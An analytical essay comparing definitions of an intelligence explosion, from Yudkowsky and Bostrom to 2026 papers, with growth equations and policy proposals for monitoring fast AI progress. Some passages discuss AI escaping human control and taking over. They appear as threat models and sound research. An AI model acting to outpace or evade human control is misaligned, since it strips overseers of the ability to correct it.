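A high k does not by itself imply a standing start, so Yudkowsky adds a further argument. A mind too weak to make improvements that matter stays stuck unless people help it. Once it is strong enough, each improvement makes the next one easier to find, and its progress accelerates. Minds in the border region between these two states improve themselves steadily but slowly. Yudkowsky thinks this region may be narrow, and that any mind inside it would be moving towards the fast side anyway. If so, outsiders would see little self-improvement until shortly before it became rapid.

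The argument is about a mind working without outside help, so it is of limited use for understanding real projects. If AI does a tenth of the research and people do the rest, together they can move through the border region at whatever pace the people set. Progress might then speed up for years before the AI could sustain it alone.

Yudkowsky thinks an intelligence explosion could start from an AI far less capable than Good's ultraintelligent machine. Natural selection produced human intelligence without foresight or any understanding of computer science, although it may have searched through 10^30 to 10^40 organisms. At the other extreme, he imagines an AI equivalent of von Neumann that works faster than any person and runs in many copies. If that AI couldn't design something better than itself, people couldn't either. His median guess for the starting point is somewhere between a slightly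 improved optimising compiler and the von Neumann AI. Such an AI might be excellent at computer science but very bad at charming people.

### Where Yudkowsky's definition is wider than its reputation

Yudkowsky thinks an AI can improve itself by editing its own code, writing a successor, designing an entirely new AI, earning money to buy server time or building a better chip factory. He counts any of these as self-improvement if the system ends up better able to solve problems. He allows that genetically engineered people could also improve themselves in this sense, but he concentrates on machines.

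He also doesn't commit to a precise timescale, allowing for "months or years, or days or seconds" between the start of sustained self-improvement and superintelligence. He thinks a design that needed centuries would be irrelevant, because a faster project would overtake it.

Nor does the explosion have to happen in one place. Yudkowsky asks whether a single AI or "a global population of AIs" could go critical, and he sketches two extremes:

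| | Extremely local | Extremely global |
|---|---|---|
| Compatibility | AI designs differ so much that improvements rarely transfer | AIs trade code and ideas freely |
| Secrecy | Leading projects hide their research | Selling an innovation pays better than hiding it |
| Number of projects | Few | Very many |
| Main source of gains | One AI's changes to itself | The worldwide economy of AIs, and published research |
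| Effect on a lead | A seven-day lead becomes unassailable | Followers catch up by buying what leaders know |

The global extreme does not fit neatly into any of Yudkowsky's three cases. The combustion case pairs modest returns with a world full of contributors, while the explosion case pairs huge returns with a single AI. If huge returns were spread across many AIs, progress would be as fast as in the explosion case and as widely distributed as in the combustion case. He acknowledges that the three cases combine several dimensions that could vary independently. By his description, then, an explosion could happen without a small project, although he predicts one.

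### Bostrom's takeoff speeds

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* classifies takeoffs by how long they last. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. ("Weeks", one of the timescales he gave in 2009, falls between moderate and fast.) Bostrom considers a slow takeoff improbable and expects any takeoff to be explosive, so he evidently counts moderate ones as explosions. A rise to superintelligence over three years could therefore be an intelligence explosion by Bostrom's standard but far too slow for Hanson's local scenario.

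His argument uses a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If the effort doubles while recalcitrance stays the same, intelligence rises twice as fast.

Bostrom gives several reasons why recalcitrance might be low once AI reaches human level. One last missing insight might make everything else work. The AI might quickly read everything on the internet, or its owners might buy it far more hardware. Meanwhile, he expects effort to increase in two phases. First, promising results attract researchers and money. Then the system reaches the "crossover", after which it supplies most of the effort, and that effort grows with its intelligence.

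*Superintelligence 6* uses Google to show how far away a crossover can be. If Google's employees spend 0.5% of their working time on searches, making its search engine 10% faster to use saves them 0.05% of that time, which hardly speeds up the next improvement. If they relied on Google's products for nearly everything, from driving to organising their thoughts, the same 10% gain would make them almost 10% more productive.

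In one of Bostrom's illustrations, constant outside effort doubles a system's capability every 18 months until the crossover. The next doubling takes 7.5 months, and capability grows a thousandfold within 18 months. This looks like a standing start in the first sense only because the model holds outside effort constant, which keeps growth steady until the crossover. Bostrom expects that effort to surge as soon as the system looks promising, which would accelerate growth before any crossover. The technologist J. Storrs Hall made a similar prediction in a comment under Muehlhauser's post. He expected AI to follow the path of aviation, where money and talent poured in once people realised that aeroplanes worked.

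The evidence for low recalcitrance has weaknesses too. A participant in the discussion under *Superintelligence 6* asked why a human-level AI that reads very fast would not have read most of the internet already, on its way to human level. Developers now train language models on enormous quantities of internet text from the outset, which uses up much of this supposed reserve before a model reaches human level. A project would probably also have bought cheap hardware earlier. The guide also looks at renewable energy to test whether money speeds up research. Public funding rose steeply around 1980, but it found surprisingly little relationship between funding and measures of technical progress.

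*Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2017) shows how much depends on recalcitrance, the denominator in Bostrom's ratio. If effort rises in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance is constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, growth is linear and there is no explosion, because a system ten times as intelligent puts in ten times the effort against ten times the recalcitrance and gains the same amount each month as before. Recalcitrance might well rise in this way if the system finds the easy improvements first.

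Benthall goes too far in writing that Bostrom doesn't mention this possibility. Bostrom expects diminishing returns in several areas, including the later stages of work on brain emulations. But he doesn't establish how recalcitrance would behave for AI between human level and superintelligence, and Benthall's equation shows that the conclusion depends on that behavior. Benthall himself doesn't regard the argument as decisive.

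### Could one project outgrow the world?

Hanson objects only to the idea that the explosion would be local, with one small team overtaking everyone, which he compares to the plot of a super-villain comic book. He argues that this could happen only if there were an enormously powerful set of undiscovered innovations in AI design, and the team found them first and kept them secret for long enough.

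In the passage Muehlhauser reproduces, Hanson gives fifteen reasons to doubt this. He argues, for example, that in 60 years of AI research, a system's overall architecture had made only a modest difference to its performance, and that progress in algorithms seemed to follow progress in hardware. He says brains resemble cities and economies, where many good details matter more than the overall plan. He adds that humans seem to have outcompeted other primates mainly by sharing culture, which might not have required a much better brain, and that few geniuses account for more than a small part of research progress. The passage gives very little support for these claims. One reader complained that the works Hanson cites support much weaker claims than his, and Muehlhauser agreed.

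In Hanson and Yudkowsky's 2008 exchange, Hanson approached the question through competition between firms. He said the best competitor pulls further ahead when quality depends on a few crucial choices, when early wins make later wins easier, and when firms differ widely in resources. Information leaks and shared standards hold it back. Hanson noted that one form of life seems to have eliminated every other on Earth, whereas farming and industry produced much less lopsided results. He attributed the difference mainly to information leaking more easily, which he took as a good sign for the future.

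Yudkowsky accepted Hanson's factors and added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes one of its inputs. He thought recursivity and the cumulative advantage from earlier wins explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not. Hanson didn't see why AIs would have more cumulative advantage than human teams with tools.

Yudkowsky developed his reply in 2013. If knowledge helps to produce more knowledge, the most advanced country should pull further and further ahead, and the fact that it doesn't seems to favour Hanson. Yudkowsky answered that knowledge spreads between countries. When he wrote, China was growing at about 8% a year and Australia at about 3%, because China could easily import what others had already discovered. But early humans' genetic improvements did not spread to chimpanzees, and humans left chimpanzees far behind. Whether an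 explosion is local therefore depends partly on whether advances spread between AI projects, as knowledge does between countries, or stay within one project, as genetic improvements do within a species.

Whether the explosion is local also depends on speed, and high enough returns make it local whatever the other factors are. Suppose two projects follow the same path a week apart, and neither can copy the other. If capability doubles every month, the leader is about 18% ahead at any given time. If it doubles every day, the leader is 128 times as capable. Yudkowsky gives an extreme example that he does not consider plausible, in which a simple trick gives its finder superintelligence in five seconds. Nobody else would be likely to discover the trick in that time.

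This is a good reply to the claim that locality is impossible, but it relies on the returns that Hanson doubts. Open-source chess programs had improved faster because their programmers shared ideas, and Hanson argued that AI designs might become more compatible. Both points moved Yudkowsky towards taking the global scenario seriously, though he still expected the local one.

### A sudden jump from one human insight

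Suppose AI remains mediocre for years because nobody has had a particular idea. A researcher then has the idea, changes the program, and within a week the system is better than people at almost everything. The rise is fast, there is little acceleration beforehand, and the team may be tiny. But people, not the AI, made the improvement, so this is not an intelligence explosion in the narrow sense.

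Bostrom mentions this sort of leap as a case of very low recalcitrance. He also describes a case that needs no great insight, in which a system has a specialised part and a general-purpose part and uses whichever gives the better answer. While the general part is the weaker of the two, improving it doesn't change the results. Once it overtakes the specialised part, the whole system suddenly starts improving at the general part's pace.

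An observer would have to see what happens after people stop contributing to tell a jump in an AI's abilities from an explosion. Fermi's pile showed both patterns on the same afternoon. When his team drew the rod out in the early steps, the neutron level rose and then flattened, as an AI's abilities might after a single insight. After the last step, the level kept climbing with nobody touching the rod. An insight can also start an explosion if it makes the AI good enough to carry on by itself, and Yudkowsky lists a basic breakthrough by researchers as one possible trigger. An observer might therefore be unable to tell a jump from an explosion in the first week.

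### No time to react

The main practical conclusion people draw from the narrow view is that they would have no time to respond. Yudkowsky infers that plans that rely on people noticing a dangerous AI and then restraining or punishing it are unlikely to work in the long run. The goals of the first AI to improve itself strongly could determine most of what happens afterwards. He doesn't assume this would be bad, since that depends on the goals.

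Bostrom classifies takeoffs by speed, which affects how people could respond. A slow takeoff would leave decades to negotiate treaties, train experts and try different policies. In a moderate one, governments could use existing institutions but might not have time to build new ones. In a fast one, almost everything would depend on preparations made beforehand.

This conclusion depends only indirectly on the self-improvement loop. A jump from one human insight could leave people with just as little time, while a loop that took thirty years would leave plenty. The conclusion doesn't require a small project either. In Yudkowsky's global extreme, AIs exchange improvements, but those improvements don't transfer easily to human brains, so the whole population of AIs could leave people behind at once. The lack of acceleration beforehand matters more, because it would deprive people of a warning.

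Fermi could safely let his reaction run for 28 minutes because he already understood neutrons well enough to predict what the pile would do. If he had kept adding bricks to see what happened, the neutron level could have doubled many times before anyone reached for a control rod. Yudkowsky thinks AI researchers have no comparable understanding of how minds improve, so he wants the work on an AI's goals to come before the AI can improve itself. He expects that a project that made its AI prove each change safe before adopting it would probably progress more slowly than its less careful rivals.

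## Definitions between the two, based on superhuman outcomes or automated AI research

Many authors keep the narrow usage's condition that AI must build better AI, but drop its requirement of a sudden start, great speed or both. Some instead distinguish an explosion from ordinary improvement by where the process ends, and others by which parts of AI development feed back into the process or by how much faster progress becomes.

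### Explosions that end in superintelligence

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguishes three levels of machine intelligence. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average person. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises:

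1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

All three hold only "absent defeaters", by which he means disasters, a lack of interest in building such systems, and deliberate efforts to prevent them.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. If AI arrived in 2100, AI+ in 2140 and AI++ in 2190, every premise would be true. He thinks "soon after" could also reasonably mean within years, but he prefers to defend the more conservative claim.

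The second premise relies on what he calls an extendible method, a way of making AI that people can easily improve to get more intelligent AI. Machine learning probably qualifies, since developers can refine the algorithm or train for longer. Brain emulation may not, because a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original.

For the third premise, Chalmers describes a chain of machines in which each beats its designer by at least as much as the first AI+ beat its own. This excludes the earlier example of machines whose gains halve each time and never reach 200. The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that shrinking gains would converge on a limit, and Chalmers pointed to this requirement in a reply also called *The Singularity*. But one can still doubt that such a chain would ever exist. Chalmers accepts that his argument may depend largely on the proportionality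 thesis.

The chain doesn't determine how quickly superintelligence arrives either. If superintelligence means 100 times human intelligence, and each machine is 10% more intelligent than its designer, getting there takes 49 generations. At one generation a year, the process takes decades, but at one every ten years it takes nearly five centuries. To support "soon after", Chalmers adds the premise that machines beyond the human level will run on much faster hardware than brains.

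An intelligence explosion in this sense could begin after years of accelerating AI progress, and the builders could be a small team or half the world. Chalmers classes people with electronic brain implants as artificial for this purpose, so they could begin the explosion, although he expects biology to limit them eventually.

He also shows that the argument does not require a single measure of intelligence. It needs an ability that helps whoever has it create systems with more of it, and a link between that ability and others that people care about. Programming might be such an ability, and if better programming goes along with better scientific reasoning, both could grow explosively. A link between programming and the capacity to be happy is less plausible.

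In *Intelligence Explosion* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon require only that a program improve itself until it vastly outperforms humans. The process would qualify whether it took a weekend or a century.

In a commentary on Chalmers's 2010 paper, Hanson argued that its loose timescale makes the conclusion too weak to be significant, because intelligence is growing anyway. IQ scores rise by about three points a decade (the Flynn effect), and culture develops as well. Chalmers replied that this rate would add 90 points in 300 years, bringing people to the level of AI+ at best. Cultural growth might do more, but by Hanson's own account human communities took about 100,000 years to make their last gain as large as the gap between mouse and human. Chalmers saw no argument for expecting another within centuries.

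The other objection is harder to answer. Chalmers worries that people will have little to offer superintelligent machines, and that the machines will have little reason to respect human law. Hanson replies in *When Is "Soon"?* that the worry makes sense if a single machine suddenly emerges from a basement, but much less sense if civilisation runs faster. He argues that even if the next 300 years bring as much change as the last 100,000, each generation will overlap with a successor of roughly comparable power, and the two can manage their conflicts as parents and children always have. Hanson concludes that "soon" is useful only relative to something else. For example, a cancer that grows ten times faster than expected is less frightening if the search for a cure goes a hundred times faster.

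Hanson is right that superintelligence within centuries doesn't by itself imply that people lose control. His comparison is less reassuring if AI reaches AI++ within decades, because many people would live through the whole change and have to deal with machines many generations ahead of them, not just their immediate successors. He anticipates this by imagining that each generation preserves a few members in plastic for people in the distant future to revive. He doubts that their presence would make conflict unmanageable. That may be true for the society that revives them, but in Chalmers's scenario we would all be in the position of the revived people.

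Someone watching AI improve also can't apply an outcome definition until the process is nearly over, because they can't tell earlier whether the AI will reach superintelligence or stall just short of it.

### Three loops and three explosions

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, classify explosions by what AI has to improve. They define an explosion loosely, as very fast progress caused by AI that builds better AI, and deliberately set no threshold. The abstract in Forethought's newsletter adds that capabilities rise "to well past human performance", but the essay itself doesn't include this condition.

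They identify three feedback loops. The table's last column gives their estimates of how far each loop could raise effective compute before reaching physical limits.

| Loop | What AI does | Main delay | Room for growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Improves algorithms, training data and other techniques | About three months to train a new leading model, and much less to refine an existing one | About 10 trillion-fold |
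| Chip technology | Designs better chips and better ways to make them | Many months to produce a large stock of the new chips | A further million-fold |
| Chip production | Works with robots to build and run more chip factories, starting with the mining of raw materials | Years to build a factory | A further 100,000-fold, and a billion-fold beyond that with all the sun's energy |

With more or better chips, developers can train larger AI models and run more copies of them. The extra copies then do more chip research or design better robots.

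Davidson and colleagues expect AI companies to automate software first because the work is entirely virtual. The companies also have direct access to their own workflows and can generate the data they need. Chip research is harder to automate, because much of the knowledge passes from master to apprentice at other firms and many experiments need physical equipment. Chip production also needs advanced robots, so it probably comes last.

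The three explosions differ in how many of these loops they require. In a software intelligence explosion, better software is enough. An AI-technology explosion also requires better chips, and a full-stack explosion requires all three loops. If the software loop is too weak on its own, one of the other two explosions could still happen.

Whether progress accelerates after full automation depends on whether doubling the input to a feedback loop more than doubles the output. This is easiest to argue for the full stack, since twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, and any improvement in robot design then raises output further. Davidson and colleagues put the chance of acceleration at about 50% for software alone, 75% for software and chip technology together, and 90% for the full stack. These figures exclude human obstacles such as regulation and war. Although the full-stack explosion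 is the most likely to accelerate, it would also be the slowest to start because it requires factories to be built first.

Growth in effective compute need not stay slow. Fruit flies can double their numbers, and so their total brain matter, in days. A fly's brain can't run arbitrary software as a chip can, and general-purpose chips may take longer to make. Still, Davidson and colleagues think effective compute might eventually double every day or so, about 100 times as fast as recent progress.

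These definitions also don't require progress to keep accelerating. If replacing human researchers with AI made progress much faster, and the new pace then held steady, that would still count as an intelligence explosion.

Who would be in control depends on which feedback loop drives the explosion. A software explosion would most likely happen in the United States, which has most of the world's AI computing power, and the leading company might pull far ahead of everyone else. An AI-technology explosion would also depend on chip firms in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. A full-stack explosion would favour countries that can expand industry quickly, such as China and the Gulf states, and would spread power most widely. A local explosion is therefore much easier to imagine with the software loop than with the full stack. This follows from the supply chain alone, regardless of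 how AI designs differ.

### Years of progress in months

On 28 September 2026, more than 20 researchers published a definition based on speed. They included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, all writing in a personal capacity, as Stan (2026) reported in *The window for action may close*. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses "intelligence explosion" for a dramatic acceleration in which AI drives its own progress so fast that years of advances happen in months or less.

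This definition drops the standing start completely. It also doesn't require AI to reach a particular level of capability, although they expect an explosion to produce highly capable or superhuman systems. In principle, AI that went from poor to mediocre at twelve times the normal pace would qualify.

The wording covers a wide range of speeds. Two years of advances in 11 months is a little over twice the normal pace, while ten years in one month is 120 times. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that turning the definition into a precise test is "tricky" and leave it for later work.

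An explosion in this sense could involve hardware, but the focus here is on software because a better model can be used for research almost immediately. As AI systems get better and faster at research, they enlarge the effective workforce, which then produces systems that enlarge it further.

They estimate the size of that workforce from OpenAI's computing power, which is enough to generate about 10 trillion tokens, or short pieces of text, every day. A model produces about 500,000 tokens on a task that would take a human researcher a working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million after allowing for uncertainty, compared with the thousands of researchers that leading AI companies employ. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems will cost about as much to run as today's models, which may be optimistic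 if the best research needs far more computation per task.

A workforce thousands of times larger wouldn't make progress thousands of times faster. Chan and colleagues list four frictions:

- Returns diminish as researchers use up the easier discoveries and duplicate each other's work.
- Experiments need computing power, and training needs data.
- Some tasks may remain hard to automate.
- Some steps take a long time however many researchers there are, such as training runs that last three months or more.

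### How strong the evidence is

The most developed evidence is about diminishing returns. If returns to research effort are above 1, growth in research labour outpaces the rising difficulty of finding new ideas, so fully automated research speeds up. Chan and colleagues use estimates by Ho and Whitfill, whose central values for three subfields of AI are between 1.2 and 1.9.

They calculate that, averaged across the subfields, each doubling of software efficiency would take about 76% as long as the one before. Training efficiency currently doubles about every 4.5 months, so the first nine doublings after full automation would take about 17 months instead of 40. By then, the pace would be more than ten times today's.

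The 17 months as a whole hardly meet their definition, since 40 months of progress in 17 is only a modest speed-up. But the last six doublings would take less than seven months, compared with 27 at today's pace. On this projection, the explosion would become recognisable roughly ten months after full automation.

The estimates are very uncertain. The 90% ranges for the three subfields are about 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so two of them include values at which automated research would slow down. The data also come from years when computing power grew rapidly, and some apparent gains from better software may have depended on larger computers. For example, the transformer, the design behind current language models, helps large training runs much more than small ones. If computing power stopped growing, returns would probably be lower than the estimates suggest.

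Other omissions have the opposite effect. Most estimates leave out the improvements that developers make after the main training run. They also treat a more capable system as equivalent to a larger number of researchers, although perhaps no number of mediocre researchers could replace a brilliant one. Yudkowsky made much the same point using chimpanzees as his example.

Training time is also a problem for the projection. Its third doubling lasts about 2.6 months, less than a single three-month training run, and its ninth lasts about two weeks. To keep to that schedule, AI would have to get most of its gains from improving existing models, or make training much shorter. Chan and colleagues mention both possibilities and say it is unclear how far either can go.

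Computing power could be a more serious obstacle. If experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that software alone can't cause an intelligence explosion. Greater efficiency doesn't solve this, because it reduces the computing power needed for experiments and training runs by the same proportion. However, researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small experiments, and an automated workforce might get better at doing so. There isn't yet enough data to settle the question.

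Data constrains progress less in some fields than in others. Internet text is growing too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress past 2028. But in mathematics and coding, models can generate their own attempts and learn from the ones that work. They can do the same in AI research, where an agent can change a training method and measure the result. Feedback in biology is slower and noisier, so an intelligence explosion might leave AI far better at AI research than at drug research.

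The evidence on hard-to-automate tasks is mostly theoretical. In a model by Davidson and others that includes both software and hardware, growth can become explosive if automation advances quickly enough, but nobody has measured which tasks will remain hard to automate or how much they matter.

Chan and colleagues conclude that there is a coherent path to an explosion and that it fits the existing evidence. That is a fair description, but a weaker claim than the tenfold figure implies on its own, since the figure assumes that returns stay at their estimated level and that none of the other frictions interferes.

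They also consider self-sustaining acceleration necessary for a software-driven explosion, meaning that AI progress must speed up even if human labour and computing power stay fixed. This goes beyond compressing years of progress into months. If automation raised the pace tenfold and it then stayed there, five years of progress would take six months, but progress would no longer be accelerating. In 2025, Davidson, one of Chan's co-authors, counted such a case as an explosion.

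### Policies for a problem of speed

Chan and colleagues base their recommendations on the expected pace. Legislatures and regulators can't keep up with progress that fast, so they would have to prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence came in.

Their first priority is to find out what is happening inside AI companies, which use their newest systems internally before anyone else can. Companies would report standard indicators to governments and outside auditors, perhaps including the share of research contributions that come from AI and how fast algorithms become more efficient. Companies would also report how they divide their research spending among people, experiments and AI labour, which would help others estimate the returns to research effort. Auditors might work inside some companies, as federal inspectors do at American nuclear plants.

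Governments would also need ways to control the pace. Chan and colleagues suggest they consider limiting how much capabilities can increase within a given period, requiring some automated research to run on isolated networks, and preparing to pause particular jobs in data centres. Rival countries would need tools to check that others were complying with any agreement. A government could also misuse these powers to slow down every company except one it favours.

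Limiting how fast AI improves makes sense if the danger is speed. Someone who defines an intelligence explosion by its outcome might prefer to stop AI at a particular level of capability, however slowly it got there.

The remaining priority is to help society adapt. Governments could write emergency plans, use AI safely in their own work, and fund medical defences against AI-assisted biological attacks. Chan and colleagues make the kind of comparison Hanson asked for. AI might speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, whereas people have to manufacture vaccines, distribute them and inject them one patient at a time. In computer security, AI might speed up attack and defence equally, so the same acceleration could do less harm.

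### How much automation "recursive self-improvement" requires

Jack Clark also co-wrote Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) with Marina Favaro. It reserves "recursive self-improvement" for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and it describes three possible futures. In one, progress stalls. In another, AI does most of the development work while people still choose the research directions and judge the results. Full recursive self-improvement happens only in the third, where the pace depends on available computing power and the discovery of more efficient algorithms.

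They think the evidence points to the second future, in which a company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. The people would still be a bottleneck. Human review of code has already become one at Anthropic, because AI writes code faster than staff can read it. But an AI company with a hundredfold gain in productivity might well fit years of research into months. That would be an intelligence explosion by the definition Clark endorsed in September, but would not involve recursive self-improvement by the one he published in June.

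Conversely, recursive self-improvement in Favaro and Clark's sense could happen without an explosion. An AI might build its successor with no human help, but take five years and produce something only slightly better.

Ord's more inclusive usage would also count research that people still direct as recursive self-improvement. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) take a similar view in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*. They expect full automation to have the largest effect, but they say that recursive improvement could take many forms, including AI that produces better training data for the next generation of models, which they think is plausibly happening already. Favaro and Clark say that recursive self-improvement has not arrived, but the two groups could agree on the facts and differ only in how they define the term.

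Favaro and Clark use the strict term to mark the point of full autonomy, when they think securing, monitoring and shaping AI systems becomes much more important. Ord wants to compare loops of different strengths, including ones that die out, so he needs a word that doesn't assume the result.

### A burst that stops and a loop that takes decades

Two examples show how these definitions differ. In the first, AI takes over software research at one company and makes five years of progress in five months. The available improvements then run out, and progress returns to its old pace. If effective compute normally grows about tenfold a year, five years of progress is a 100,000-fold increase. Davidson and colleagues equate a 1,000-fold increase with a jump the size of the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, so the burst would produce a little less than two such jumps.

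In the second example, software hardly improves. AI designs better chips, and robots build the factories that make them, along with the mines and power stations that supply the factories. Each round takes years. After 30 years, AI is far more intelligent than any person.

| Definition | Five-month burst | Thirty-year factory loop |
|---|---|---|
| Chalmers | An explosion only if it ends in superintelligence | An explosion if AI ends up far enough beyond people, since decades are soon enough |
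| Muehlhauser and Salamon | An explosion only if AI ends up vastly better than people | An explosion, if building factories counts as self-improvement |
| Davidson and colleagues | A small software explosion | A full-stack explosion, once progress becomes very fast |
| Chan and colleagues | An explosion, if progress was self-sustaining while it lasted | Not an explosion, unless some later stretch fits years of progress into months |
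| Narrow usage | Fast enough, but the standing start is still in question | Too slow |

The burst and the loop can represent the same acceleration. Five years of progress in five months is twelve times the normal pace, and a factory loop that achieved 360 years of progress in 30 would also be twelve times as fast. Chan and colleagues' wording includes the burst but excludes the loop because it specifies months. That is reasonable for a paper about government, since a legislature that needs two years to pass a law can respond to a 30-year change but not to a five-month one. It is less reasonable for someone who wants to know whether AI will end up far beyond human control, because the loop produces much more progress in total.

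The two examples could also be stages of one process. Davidson and colleagues describe a "bumpy" scenario, in which a limited software explosion levels off and growth speeds up again later as chips and factories improve. In their "gradual" scenario, progress starts slowly and eventually becomes extremely fast. They say that neither has received much strategic thinking, relatively speaking. Auditors inside AI companies would be well placed to notice a software explosion, but much of a full-stack explosion would happen in mines, power stations and chip factories, under several governments.

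## Definitions by the shape of the growth curve

Economists and others who model AI progress often define an intelligence explosion by the shape of the growth curve instead. These definitions don't depend on how long the process takes or whether it ends in superintelligence. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, require capabilities to reach infinity. This is the strictest of four definitions in their September 2026 paper, which separates ideas that people often conflate.

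### Four definitions, from feedback loop to infinity

- A feedback loop only requires output to return as input, and AI has had such loops for a long time.
- R&D automatability means that AI can make technological improvements by itself, at least equivalent to those of human researchers and at the same cost.
- Self-sustaining acceleration means that AI systems are enough to speed up progress in AI capabilities while outside inputs, such as human labour and computing power for training, stay fixed.
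- An intelligence explosion means that AI capabilities reach infinity in finite time.

Automatability is about what AI could do, so a company might have AI as good as its researchers and still employ them because of regulation or slow adoption.

Automatability doesn't guarantee acceleration, because ideas may get harder to find. Acceleration also doesn't require full automatability, because the definition holds human labour fixed but doesn't set it to zero. A company with a constant staff could therefore have self-sustaining acceleration while its people still did some work that AI couldn't.

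### How the loops add up

The condition for self-sustaining acceleration uses elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output from a 1% change in one input. If 1% more researchers make 0.5% more discoveries, the elasticity is 0.5.

Let A be algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a model of a given ability needs half as much computing power to train. By one simple measure, the training needed to match the language model GPT-2, efficiency rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. Cunningham and colleagues trace two loops from A back to the rate at which A improves:

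- Existing algorithms directly affect the search for new ones. They may provide tools for further discoveries, or they may have used up the easy ones.
- Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds improvements faster. This is the "core feedback loop", and it has two links.

Suppose A rises by 1%. The direct loop raises the flow of improvements by 0.4%. The core loop raises capabilities by 0.8%, and each 1% rise in capabilities raises the flow by 0.6%, which adds another 0.48%. Elasticities multiply along a loop, because each link scales the effect of the one before it, and they add across loops, so the total elasticity is 0.88.

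For progress to accelerate, the total has to exceed 1. The growth rate of A is the flow of improvements divided by A itself, so when A goes up by 1%, the flow has to go up by more than 1% for the growth rate to rise. At 0.88, growth slows down. If AI took on more of the research, so that each 1% of capability raised the flow by 0.9%, the total would be 1.12 and progress would speed up without any extra people or chips. (A rough calibration in the same paper puts the loops of 2026 below the threshold.)

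The total can also fall again. If a program uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity, even a perfect version can only be twice as efficient. AI that mostly improved programs like this could accelerate its own progress for a while, until there was no efficiency left to gain. Cunningham and colleagues would still consider this temporary, self-sustaining acceleration notable, but it wouldn't be an intelligence explosion.

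The result also depends on what counts as an outside input. More capable AI earns money, which pays for more chips and data, which make AI more capable. These economic loops add to the total. For the first two loops, the condition can be rewritten as the core loop divided by 1 minus the direct loop, with a threshold of 1. In the first example, this gives 0.48 ÷ 0.6 = 0.8. If the economic loops contributed another 0.25, the total of 1.05 would pass the threshold. So two people could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether AI progress was sustaining its own acceleration, if one treated new chips as an outside input and the other counted them as a product of AI.

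### Ord's equation

Ord, in his August 2026 paper, starts from an equation that many models of recursive self-improvement share:

dA/dt = k × A^r

The left side is how fast A rises, k sets the pace, and r sets the shape of the curve. When A goes up by 1%, the right side goes up by about r%, so r is the total elasticity from the previous example. If r is 0, A grows in a straight line. If r is 0.5, it grows with the square of time, and if r is 1, it grows exponentially. Above 1, it follows a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a definite date, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity. Each doubling then takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. With r equal to 2, each doubling takes half as long as the last, as in Solomonoff's argument about processor speed.

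As long as r stays constant, self-sustaining acceleration always leads to an intelligence explosion, since both occur exactly when r is above 1. Under other equations, acceleration can sustain itself without leading to an intelligence explosion. Ord's main example replaces A^r with A log A. Growth is then super-exponential, meaning that it eventually overtakes every exponential, but it never reaches infinity.

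The doubling times show why. Suppose A starts at 2 and initially grows at 69% a year. Under A log A, successive doublings take about 8.3, 4.9, 3.5 and 2.7 months. They keep getting shorter, but too slowly for their sum to converge. The first thousand doublings take about 6.9 years and the first million take 13.8. The elasticity is always above 1 but falls towards it, so the curve has self-sustaining acceleration forever without ever having an intelligence explosion in the sense of Cunningham and colleagues.

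Any such equation has a singularity if the times taken by each small rise in A, all the way to infinity, add up to a finite total. For A log A the total is infinite, so there is no singularity, but squaring the logarithm makes the total finite.

Ord accepts that A log A occupies a narrow zone, but he thinks such an equation could plausibly arise if A were the number of AI researchers and each became slightly more productive as the others' work spread, in proportion to the logarithm of A. Ray Kurzweil, whom many people associate with the technological singularity, preferred this form to one with r above 1. According to Sandberg, Kurzweil tentatively ruled out faster growth because he considered infinite information unlikely.

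### Two quantities called r

The exponent r in these models comes from a standard economic account of research by Charles Jones:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

L is the amount of research labour, and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ is at most 1. If it is below 1, doubling the number of researchers working at once less than doubles progress, because they get in each other's way. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find.

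If AI does all the research, the amount of labour is the available computing power multiplied by the efficiency with which AI uses it. With a fixed stock of chips, L therefore rises in proportion to A. Substituting A for L gives an exponent of 1 + λ − β, which is Ord's r. The direct loop contributes 1 − β of this, and the core loop contributes λ.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, use the same letter for a different quantity, the returns to research effort. This is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research, and it equals λ ÷ β in Jones's notation. Cunningham and colleagues get the same ratio by dividing the elasticity of discoveries with respect to research effort by 1 minus the direct loop.

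| λ | β | Ord's r (1 + λ − β) | Returns to research effort (λ ÷ β) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.25 | Accelerates |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.67 | Accelerates |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | Exponential |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.63 | Slows down |

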